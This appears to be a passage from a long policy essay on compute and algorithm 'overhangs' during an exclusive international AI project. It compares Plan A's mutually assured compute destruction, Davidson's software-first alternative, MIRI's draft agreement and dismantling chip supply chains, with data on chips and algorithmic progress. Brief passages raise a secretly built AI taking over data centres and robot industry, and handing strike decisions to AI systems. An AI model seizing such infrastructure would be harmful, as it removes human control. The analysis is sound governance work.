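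But the argument might be stronger for an outside AI company that owns its own models. During a pause, the leading companies still sell the best AI that exists, whereas during an exclusive phase they would compete with a body that sells something better and could lose customers, investors and researchers to it. The number of chips in the world would keep growing while the companies most eager to train frontier models got poorer. This would matter less if the body did not let others use its systems.

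The loss of engineering skill is also a smaller obstacle than after a long pause, when nobody would have been practising frontier training. The body's staff would practise it all the time, and under MacAskill's plan so would engineers from the companies the body hires. After the opening, one of those companies could resume with experienced people while its competitors were still learning, so the jump might be large for a few developers and small for the rest.

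Outsiders would also learn what works from the body's success. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that closes 10.6% of its gap with the leader each month as knowledge spreads. At that rate, the spread of knowledge alone would close about three-quarters of a fixed gap in a year. The rate is an assumption, chosen so that a follower six months behind would catch up in twelve, and knowledge would presumably spread more slowly from a body that guarded its secrets well. In the same model, a two-year pause that both sides obey cuts the catch-up time from twelve months to under six.

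Knowing what works also partly answers the calendar-time objection. Suppose the body needed twenty week-long research cycles to reach its present level, and fifteen of them were dead ends. An outsider who learned which five had succeeded could skip the others and save fifteen weeks without running any experiment faster. Beyond the body's frontier, outsiders would have nobody to copy and would have to spend time on dead ends of their own.

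## Whether to let chips accumulate under mutual control or to limit them

The sceptics' arguments make an overnight jump unlikely, but a year of progress might still happen in a few weeks. People who design long restraints on AI mostly accept this and disagree about which inputs should build up while the restraints last. AI can progress under such a regime only if compute grows or algorithms improve, and developers can use whatever has built up if the regime ends.

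The AI Futures Project would let compute grow and hold algorithms back, while Davidson leans towards the reverse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, would ban both large training runs and the research behind them. Others would dismantle the industry that makes the chips. All these proposals were designed for pacts that bind every developer, so they work somewhat differently when one body keeps advancing while everyone else waits.

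### The case for letting compute grow

Plan A favours letting compute grow largely because of "safety taxes", the extra resources needed for AI that people can understand and control, such as very large models that reason in readable text. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo imagines a safe method that needs ten times as much compute. At Plan A's early growth rate of fivefold a year, the extra chips would arrive in about seventeen months. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have to work much more slowly or give up the method.

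Kokotajlo also suspects that much of the danger comes from new kinds of AI. He thinks a larger version of a familiar model is only slightly riskier, but if AI systems invent new kinds of AI, the techniques that controlled the old kind might stop working. Governments also have no way to uninvent an algorithm, although they can destroy chips.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, adds that algorithms leak to secret projects, while inspectors can watch and guard chips. The co-author's personal guess is that the chance of a great future is 95% after ten years of Plan A if governments carry it out well, 50% after ten years of simple compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. But a colleague estimates a 50% chance that such a deal would break down or seriously degrade within its first ten years, so even by the team's own estimates, the accumulated chips may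 well become a problem.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Their answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this and recommends both. In one, new American chips work only while they receive codes from China, and vice versa.

The other way is for each country to build its new data centres where the other could seize them if the deal failed. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, or in other countries willing to host them. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before they could be captured. China would not have to fire missiles at data centres near Washington, so the crisis would be less likely to become a world war.

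According to the co-author's post, the sites should be close to the rival because chips farther away could survive the collapse. The owner might manage to defend distant sites, the two countries might go to war over them, or the rival might decide that an attack wasn't worth it.

Each country would also keep some compute in "cold storage", safe from the other side. These reserves would be much smaller than the stock in use and would reflect the balance of power before the deal. The post suggests that the reserves also include things that are fairly safe to keep, such as chips with a safe model permanently built in.

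Governments would have to destroy almost all of the world's compute to return to the starting point. If the stock grew 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, as Davidson expects, destroying 99% of it would still leave a hundred times the 2030 stock. They would have to destroy 99.99% to undo the growth. So a few surviving data centres would matter more with each year that the deal lasted.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

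In the Forethought essay on dry tinder, Davidson doubts that governments would notice a violation in time. If stored compute had made an intelligence explosion fast enough, a delay of several days could be fatal, and a country that lost its chips might still keep what it had learned. Kokotajlo answers that under Plan A, companies would publish logs of the research in their data centres as it happened, so rival companies, academics and foreign governments could all check them for problems. He thinks this would work better than auditors who visit once a month, or a small permanent team that might not recognise a dangerous experiment. An exclusive body that kept its methods secret would lose this safeguard, and its members would have to rely on the kind of small inspection team that Kokotajlo distrusts.

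The destruction could also take too long, especially if the country that broke the deal was ready to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests that countries keep their own armed forces away from the regions where they have data centres. If Europe caught up and became a third major power, some of its data centres would probably be within China's reach and others within America's, so the United States would have to trust China to help disable all of Europe's compute. An international project with many members would have this problem from the start if they all held large stocks of chips.

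Davidson worries most that leaders would not carry out the threatened destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Under mutually assured compute destruction, the fear of retaliation would also discourage a country from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. China would also fall further behind, since in the 2040 figures it has a little over half as much compute as the United States, but would have a tenth as much after both sides fell back on their reserves.

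Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because a country that still had chip factories and a huge workforce of robots could quickly replace them. Plan A therefore also puts factories and robots where a rival can destroy them, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to putting factories and robots within a rival's reach.

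Kokotajlo replies in the interview that the cost should be huge, so that governments would use destruction only to prevent something they feared even more and would settle other disputes by ordinary diplomacy. If it were cheap, they would threaten it over tariffs. But he concedes that the threat could fail. A new American president might accept companies' claims that they could now build superintelligence safely, and other governments, partly convinced, might not dare to wreck their economies to stop the companies. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be better than the present course. The world would have had several years to prepare, and the other governments would have held back only because they thought the risk was fairly low.

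Davidson argues that they might also hold back because the cost was too high. Kokotajlo himself expects the cost to rise as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. The threat would then become less believable while the chips piled up. Davidson's possible fix is to hand the decision over to highly reliable AI systems as the overhang grows, and let those systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation.

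Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, worries that governments might act too quickly. Some nuclear forces can survive a first strike, which lets their owners wait, but a government that expected to lose its exposed data centres might attack first or respond to a false alarm. Automatic destruction would make a false alarm even more dangerous. The reserves might even tempt the United States to start the exchange, since on Davidson's figures it would end up with a much larger lead over China.

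A separate critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan describes this stalemate in detail but has no real procedures for making decisions. Without them, a disagreement about a risky experiment could more easily grow into a dispute over whether to destroy the chips.

### Letting software advance instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, developers would have better methods but few extra chips, and building more would take time. Davidson accepts that progress through compute is probably safer in itself, but he thinks people will eventually have to learn how to align efficient AI whose reasoning they can't read. Otherwise they would always have to live with forbidden algorithms that somebody might use.

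Davidson also argues that starting with software has more option value, meaning that it keeps more choices open until more is known. Nobody knows yet whether inspectors could reliably detect violations, whether governments could eliminate secret projects, or whether leaders would let AI decide when to destroy data centres. If a regime begins with software and later finds that it can't make the new systems safe, it can still build more chips, though slowly. If it begins with hardware and later finds that the threat of destruction doesn't work, it has to persuade people to give up an enormous quantity of valuable equipment. He therefore leans towards starting with software, although he isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

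Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it. He and Davidson differ mainly over which kind of progress is harder to reverse. Chips are easy to destroy physically but politically hard to give up, while algorithms can't be unlearned. The less someone trusts governments to keep a painful promise, the more reason they have to prefer Davidson's version to Plan A.

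Keeping the option open has a drawback that Davidson does not discuss. If a regime improved software for five years, switched to building chips, and collapsed some years later, developers would have both much better algorithms and many more chips. The option is therefore most useful if software advances very slowly before the switch, or if the switch comes early.

The larger drawback is that algorithmic improvements could leak to secret projects. MIRI's 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. Suppose a regime slowed this to threefold every two years. After ten years, the same chips could do 3⁵ = 243 times as much. According to the *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* post, a competent secret Chinese project could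 divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If every improvement leaked and worked on its chips, this project could do slightly more after ten years than all the world's chips could do at the start (0.005 × 243 ≈ 1.2). The lawful projects would still have about two hundred times as much compute, but the secret one might be dangerous by itself.

Davidson would reduce the leakage with better security and by favouring algorithms that help only people with a great deal of compute. Developers could also design software and hardware together, so that the best software ran very inefficiently on a secret project's chips. An exclusive body could probably do all this more easily than dozens of competing companies. The co-author estimates in a post that secret projects could use 38% of all progress if research were fully public, but only 7% if researchers worked in long-term isolation with almost no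 outside contact. Isolation would also cut the share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public from about 90% to essentially nothing.

Regulators may also find it hard to slow software progress. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Foreign academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter. By the time officials have discussed it, several other companies have copied the method and nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The commenter doubts that regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. This would be a problem for Plan A, which has to hold algorithms back while compute grows, and for Davidson, who wants software to advance at a chosen pace.

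A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce *AI 2040*, suggests relying less on such judgments. In this version, which the staff member calls Plan A*, governments would tightly restrict the supply of compute but let researchers keep improving algorithms. The shortage itself would slow them down. The staff member thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, longer than Plan A aims for.

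### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would not let AI advance by either route. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover fairly small companies.

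The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Without such a ban, the threefold annual gain would force inspectors to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. A single discovery could also bring years of gains at once. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. MIRI thinks the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

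The draft limits the overhang in hardware far less than the overhang in methods. Owners could keep using their chips to run existing AI, and the coalition would track new chips as factories made them. The draft acknowledges that this could leave little time to stop a country that openly broke the agreement. If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, that country might need a decade or more to build what it required. The draft keeps the chips as a compromise between safety, cost and what governments might accept, and relies on strong inspections and enforcement to compensate for the added risk.

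One of its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a cautious, globally monitored AI development project, so a pause of this kind could come before an exclusive phase. The new project could use the accumulated chips if it could obtain them. Otherwise, they would be a store of unused compute for outsiders.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, called for going further. A commenter on *AI 2040* set out what this might involve. Governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on them. They would also destroy the equipment for building those machines and disperse the engineering teams, so that people gradually lost the know-how. The commenter expected that if the agreement failed, rebuilding everything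 and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive the agreement.

One person on the AI Futures Project side replied that hidden chips would matter more if the chip supply chain were dismantled. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage because the open projects would be so much larger. In a world without a chip industry, the same project might be the most powerful anywhere. By 2040 it might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. This person still thought that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better.

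The commenter answered that spies would probably find such a project (over 70% likely) and that governments serious enough to destroy their own factories would bomb it. Its chips would also wear out, perhaps after about five years, and it would have nowhere to buy more. If it built a very capable AI, that AI would have no vast data centres or robot industry to take over, whereas Plan A would provide both. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on governments staying alert for decades after most of the visible danger has gone.

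Kokotajlo argues that if a tiny fraction of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, today's main projects, which have most of the chips, could probably do it in a few months. So the fear of small secret projects is a reason to want some kind of restraint. But it is also a reason against dismantling in particular, because no large lawful project would then exist to stay ahead of a secret one.

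Dismantling would also leave people with little advanced AI to help solve the alignment problem. Another reply in the discussion made this objection and added that a pause without more capable AI would bring much less benefit than Plan A, even if progress were very slow after the pause collapsed. The commenter was instead counting on a more peaceful and democratic world to handle AI better a century from now.

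### What would lie ready on opening day

If each approach lasted for ten years and then ended, it would leave developers with different things to use.

| Approach | Chips | Methods | Main obstacle to a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Up to 10,000 times the original stock | Published, including the forbidden ones | Destruction of the chips, if governments carry it out |
| Davidson's alternative | About the original stock | Much better than at the start | Time to build data centres and chip factories |
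| MIRI's draft | The original stock and any later production | Little better than at the start | Time to restart research and large training runs |
| Dismantling | Few, some of them hidden | Little better, except in secret projects | A decade or two to rebuild the industry |

The first row depends on how the restraint ends. Mutually assured compute destruction is a response to a collapse. At a planned opening, nobody has broken the agreement, so nobody has a reason to destroy chips, and they all remain. Members could agree to scrap most of them beforehand, but they would bear the same economic cost without an emergency to justify it. So even a perfect system of mutual destruction would do little to reduce the overhang at the planned end of an exclusive phase.

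Davidson's alternative would leave outsiders with few chips, but their existing chips could suddenly become much more useful. If an exclusive body had made algorithms 243 times more efficient and published them on the day others were allowed to compete again, every outside data centre that could run them would immediately become up to 243 times more productive. Theft of the algorithms could have the same effect.

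An exclusive project could also add as many chips as safer methods required while its members froze the number that anyone else could own. Rivals would find this combination hard to negotiate in a pact like Plan A. Outsiders would then have little hardware when they were allowed to compete again. In the meantime they would depend on the project for most advanced AI, and if the arrangement collapsed, the states that hosted its data centres could try to seize the largest stock of compute in the world. Davidson's point about option value applies strongly to the outside chips, because members could allow more of them later if the exclusive phase went well, but would find it very hard to take them away once companies and their customers relied on them.

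## Whether chips, capital and ideas would keep accumulating

The members of an exclusive project could cap the number of chips that outsiders own. If they didn't, the number would depend on how many chips people still wanted to buy for the AI they were allowed to build. Sceptics expect orders to drop once outside companies can no longer sell a better model every year. Data from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far orders would have to drop before the stock of chips shrank, and whether investment and research would largely stop too. But they come from an industry in open competition, so they are only indirect evidence about a period when one project alone is allowed to advance the frontier.

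### Who uses the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was three times as much as a year earlier. Between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation, since data centres take some months to install the chips they buy. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It also found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

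The companies that an exclusive project would shut out of the frontier use only part of the world's AI compute. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or between 38% and 51% of the chips then in operation. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers that year. If the other four did the same, frontier research took between a fifth and a quarter of the world's AI compute. The rest went to serving customers, running weaker language models, selecting advertisements and social media posts, and other work that an exclusive project would probably allow.

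The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers has been rising, at least at OpenAI. In 2024 it was less than a third: the company spent $1.8 billion on compute for customers and about $4 billion on compute for training and research, according to Epoch AI. Much of the research might also continue under a ban. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training runs that produced its models. A rule that limited only the size of a training run would leave many of those experiments legal.

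These proportions may not last. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and hold about 80% within five years if their compute keeps quadrupling each year and the world's total keeps tripling. If an exclusive phase began then, and research still used half of the two companies' compute, a ban on frontier research could remove about 40% of the demand for AI chips. The sceptics' argument about falling orders therefore gets stronger the later the phase begins.

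Counting chips also understates what their owners can do with them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. In an intelligence explosion, most researchers would be AI agents, so even a fixed stock of chips could support a faster explosion with each year that passed.

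### How long a chip stays useful

The stock also shrinks as owners retire old chips, and experts disagree about how soon that happens. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta write off their AI hardware over roughly five or six years. Brightman, as reported by Fortune (2026), argues that the hardware stops covering its costs much sooner. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years, because heat and electrical stress wear the chips out and because newer ones are so much faster. The computer scientist David Bader says in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) that chips can train AI models for 18 to 24 months, then answer users' queries for about five more years.

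Some evidence supports the longer estimates. Nvidia's finance chief said in late 2025 that chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still running. Fortune (2025) covered a note from the research firm Alpine Macro, which pointed out that better software can make a five-year-old A100 chip two to three times as fast as when it was new. The firm also expected demand for answering queries to keep older chips in use.

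For an overhang, a chip's physical life matters more than its commercial life. A four-year-old chip might be unprofitable to run in an ordinary year because newer ones use less electricity for the same work. But once competition was allowed again, a company in a hurry could still train on it if the chip still worked and nobody had scrapped it.

The table shows how purchases and retirements would change the stock of chips, measured in millions of H100-equivalents. It starts with a stock of 20 million and purchases of 13 million in the latest year, which is roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025, and assumes that owners retire a fifth of the stock each year. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has historically risen by about 30% a year, so a fixed budget buys more each year.

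| End of year | Purchases grow 2.5-fold a year | Spending halves, then stays flat | Computing power bought halves, then stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 24.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 120.1 | 30.5 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 299.2 | 38.7 | 26.1 |

Halving the world's spending on AI chips would greatly slow the growth in computing power but not stop it. After five years, the total would still be more than three times its original size, or about 40% larger if chips stopped improving. Purchases would have to fall by about 70%, to 4 million chips a year, before more chips were retired than bought.

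The result depends heavily on how long chips last. If owners retired half of the stock each year, a 23% fall in purchases would be enough to shrink it. With spending halved, the stock would drop to about 18 million in the first year, and better chips would bring it back to 24 million by the third. If chips also stopped improving, the stock would keep falling towards 13 million.

These figures cover the whole world, including the chips an exclusive body would buy itself. If total spending stayed flat and the body took half of each year's output, the outsiders' stock would follow the middle column of the table. If the body bought most of the output, the outsiders' stock could shrink while the chip industry kept growing. This is the main way an exclusive phase could produce a smaller hardware overhang than Plan A, where nobody takes chips out of the companies' reach.

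### Whether the money would wait

Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use up savings, borrow or raise money from investors. So at present the largest buyers are spending their cash on hardware about as fast as it comes in, rather than building up a reserve for AI.

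Investors have also begun to doubt that the spending will pay off. MacCarthy and Klaus describe the events in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (2026). In October, the research firm Gartner estimated that through 2030 the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The following week, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell by 17%. In early November, a market crash wiped out about $3 trillion of value.

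People disagree about what caused the crash. It came just after the Democrats' sweeping victory in the US midterm elections, and on one account investors were fleeing the regulation they expected to follow. MacCarthy and Klaus think the main cause was that investors recognized there had been overinvestment, since AI shares had already fallen sharply before the vote. If the mere prospect of regulation could erase so much value, a ban on frontier development during an exclusive phase would presumably drive away a lot of investment. If overinvestment was the cause, we can infer less from the crash about how investors would react to a ban. Either way, the $3 trillion was a fall in the value of shares and did not come out of companies' building budgets, though lower share prices do make it harder for companies to raise more money.

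MacCarthy and Klaus expect AI companies to respond to a shortage of new data centres by spending less on training and more on serving customers, where the revenue is. They think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. The slowdown they describe affects every developer, but a company that had lost permission to train frontier models would have an even stronger reason to do the same. MacCarthy and Klaus also admit that this shift might not be commercially viable, because corporate customers are becoming more cautious and moving to cheaper models.

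Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, is more confident about demand. He argued in September that AI agents use so much computing power that the world needs all the data centres companies are building. OpenAI's products earned about $6 billion in the last five months of 2025, and the compute for serving customers cost about $4 billion, according to Epoch AI. This gives his argument some support, because revenue from services could cover the cost of the chips that provide them, though OpenAI had other running costs.

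Part of the money would probably go into ordinary AI services and part would leave. The part most likely to leave is money invested in the hope of much more powerful AI. Gartner's estimates leave a $3.4 trillion gap between spending and revenue by 2030. Investors who rely on future frontier models to close that gap would have little reason to stay if somebody else had the sole right to build them.

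Investors would leave very little money idle, because they can buy shares in other industries and sell them when the opening approaches. Capital therefore doesn't have to accumulate to be available. A credible opening date could bring it back a year or two early. If it came back only on the day, it would add little to a surge in the first months, since even the fastest large data centres take about a year to build. Local opposition may slow construction. American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to MacCarthy and Klaus.

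### How fast ideas improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. Many estimates are around three- or fourfold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which costs halve every six to eight months. Two are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running one. The post attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. During an exclusive phase, outsiders could distil the international project's best models if it sold access to them. They would lose this source of progress if the project kept those models to itself.

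Ideas matter for an overhang only if outsiders could use them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates shared ideas from company secrets by comparing the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. Advances available to everyone reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Differences between companies explained 14–18% of the variation in performance. But among the best models, 80–90% of performance came from the amount of compute used, which had grown about 5,000-fold.

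Well below the frontier, methods mattered far more. The compute a major developer needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold over the period. This suggests that during an exclusive phase, outsiders with good methods and few chips could repeat the body's older achievements but would struggle to pass it. The comparison has a weakness here, since some of the efficient small models probably learned from larger ones. Mertens and colleagues also found very large differences in efficiency between models from the same company, which they could not fully explain.

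### How much progress depends on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure how much past progress depended on large training runs. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

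In these small models, the innovations tested made training less than ten times as efficient. Including published estimates for other improvements, the total gain was still under a hundredfold. The innovations also overlapped. Multiplying their separate benefits implied a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but a model that used all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. A company that released ten years of stored-up methods at once might likewise gain less than its separate tests suggested.

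Most of the missing progress came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 implies a 352-fold gain. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which contributed a factor of 3.7. All other improvements contributed a factor of about 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives an overall gain of roughly 3,400-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that gain, counted in orders of magnitude.

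The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the 352-fold figure depends on a trend continuing far beyond that size. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The study is still good evidence that scale matters, though its estimate of the size of the effect is unreliable.

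The word "small" can also be misleading. The 2023 training runs in this calculation used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. MAGIC's proposed limit of 10^24 is about 77 times higher, and MacAskill's limit of 10^27 is higher still. Under either limit, outsiders could therefore have used all the scale-dependent gains in the study. They would miss only improvements that first become useful above the limit, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

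The finding that benefits depend on scale does not mean that people have to discover ideas at large scale. Some AI safety researchers expect the next great advance to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. The transformer's history is compatible with that, because its advantage was visible in tiny models even though its full value appeared only as training runs grew.

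Other ideas would be hard to find without large experiments. The older rule for dividing up compute was wrong partly because researchers derived it from models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better. Outsiders would probably test such a method once and drop it, while the exclusive body might discover its value.

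A smaller experiment gives some support to the view that limited compute is enough. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per training run. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little less than a doubling every year. That is slower than the usual estimates for the frontier, but it would still add up over a long exclusive phase. Better data may also be easier to stockpile than better engineering, since a company can keep collecting and cleaning text without large training runs.

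### What happens to ideas when compute stops growing

Past progress took place while researchers had more compute each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what might happen if that growth slowed. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*, where *E* is the compute used for experiments. A higher *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a higher *λ* means that extra experiments help more. After a while, efficiency grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI, so efficiency would grow nearly as fast as experimental compute. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still get better, but by a smaller percentage each year.

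They apply this to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with 50% reliability, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length, or reduce it by about 45% when they also account for the work of human researchers. Their evidence for the model comes from two families of language models, and they don't consider it decisive. They also assume that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible, so the result isn't evidence against one.

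Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect of scale is real but probably small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain comes from the larger run. If the company used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain would be 2.5 times. Algorithmic progress at constant compute would then be somewhat slower than it looked, but far from zero.

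Davidson's conclusion is compatible with the large effect that Gundlach and colleagues found. They compared modern methods with those of 2012, so the difference could widen over ten years of growing compute. Davidson compares each year's methods with the previous year's. His comparison is more relevant to outsiders at a fixed threshold while the exclusive phase lasts. The longer comparison matters more when outsiders may compete again, because they would suddenly apply years of methods to much larger runs. Davidson's numbers are invented, and he asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would replace them.

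Davidson's model and that of Whitfill and colleagues also hold different things fixed. A threshold on training runs would limit the size of each experiment, but companies could still run more experiments as they bought more chips. Whitfill and colleagues would then predict continued progress in algorithms. Whether ideas keep accumulating thus depends partly on whether chips do.

### OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026

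In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave unusually detailed data on the company's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. The data show loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Pachocki hoped developers could use such figures to agree on shared safety measures.

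METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed 13 of the models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that a model assigned to the correct next fragment of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% after it.

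This is strong evidence that AI can improve abruptly, but it is little evidence of how research would go without frontier compute. OpenAI had increased its computing power about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and the loss curve combines the benefits of that compute and of new ideas. The test also used a small amount of text from OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be a product of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

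One explanation of the acceleration makes it look like a small overhang. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied its stored-up research, and then used the compute that had accumulated in the meantime. Gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

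If gw is right, ideas can accumulate for two years while nobody trains a much larger model, and developers can then use those ideas within months. That supports Davidson's side of the argument. But OpenAI's researchers had enormous clusters for their experiments throughout, and the company kept its revenue and staff. Under a strict threshold, outsiders would have less computing power, less revenue and fewer staff.

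OpenAI was also making progress that doesn't show up in the loss curve. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and that the company's improvements between them came almost entirely after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. If an exclusive project limited only outsiders' pretraining, they might therefore still improve in other ways.

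### Published, forbidden and secret ideas

Outsiders would already be using most published ideas in the AI they were allowed to build. When they could compete again, the further gain from those ideas would come from applying them in larger training runs. The supply of published ideas might also shrink, because outsiders now learn from companies at the frontier, and an exclusive body with good security would publish much less.

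Ideas that outsiders knew but could not use would keep their full value until others could compete again. Under MacAskill's rules, for example, a company might work out how to make its AI automate research but have no permission to train such a system. The debate about voluntary limits has raised a similar concern. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, discusses a proposal that companies stop at agreed levels of loss until they can monitor their AI better. As Lorica summarises one of Anthropic's objections, the companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train models, and would then have a backlog of these when the limit rose. A ban on the research itself, like the one MIRI proposes, would reduce this backlog but would be much harder to enforce than a limit on training runs.

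The exclusive body's secrets would probably grow fastest. It could test ideas at full scale, and it might be the only one with AI that speeds up research. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. The 14–18% that Mertens and colleagues attribute to individual companies is therefore a poor guide to how much a monopolist might know that others don't. These secrets would add to the outsiders' overhang only if outsiders learned them.

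Chips are the most likely to keep accumulating. People want them for services that would remain legal. If chips last around five years, purchases could also fall by more than half without the stock shrinking. The project's members would decide whether outsiders own the added chips. Capital would probably shrink or move elsewhere, but that matters less because it could return quickly and would then take a year or more to become data centres.

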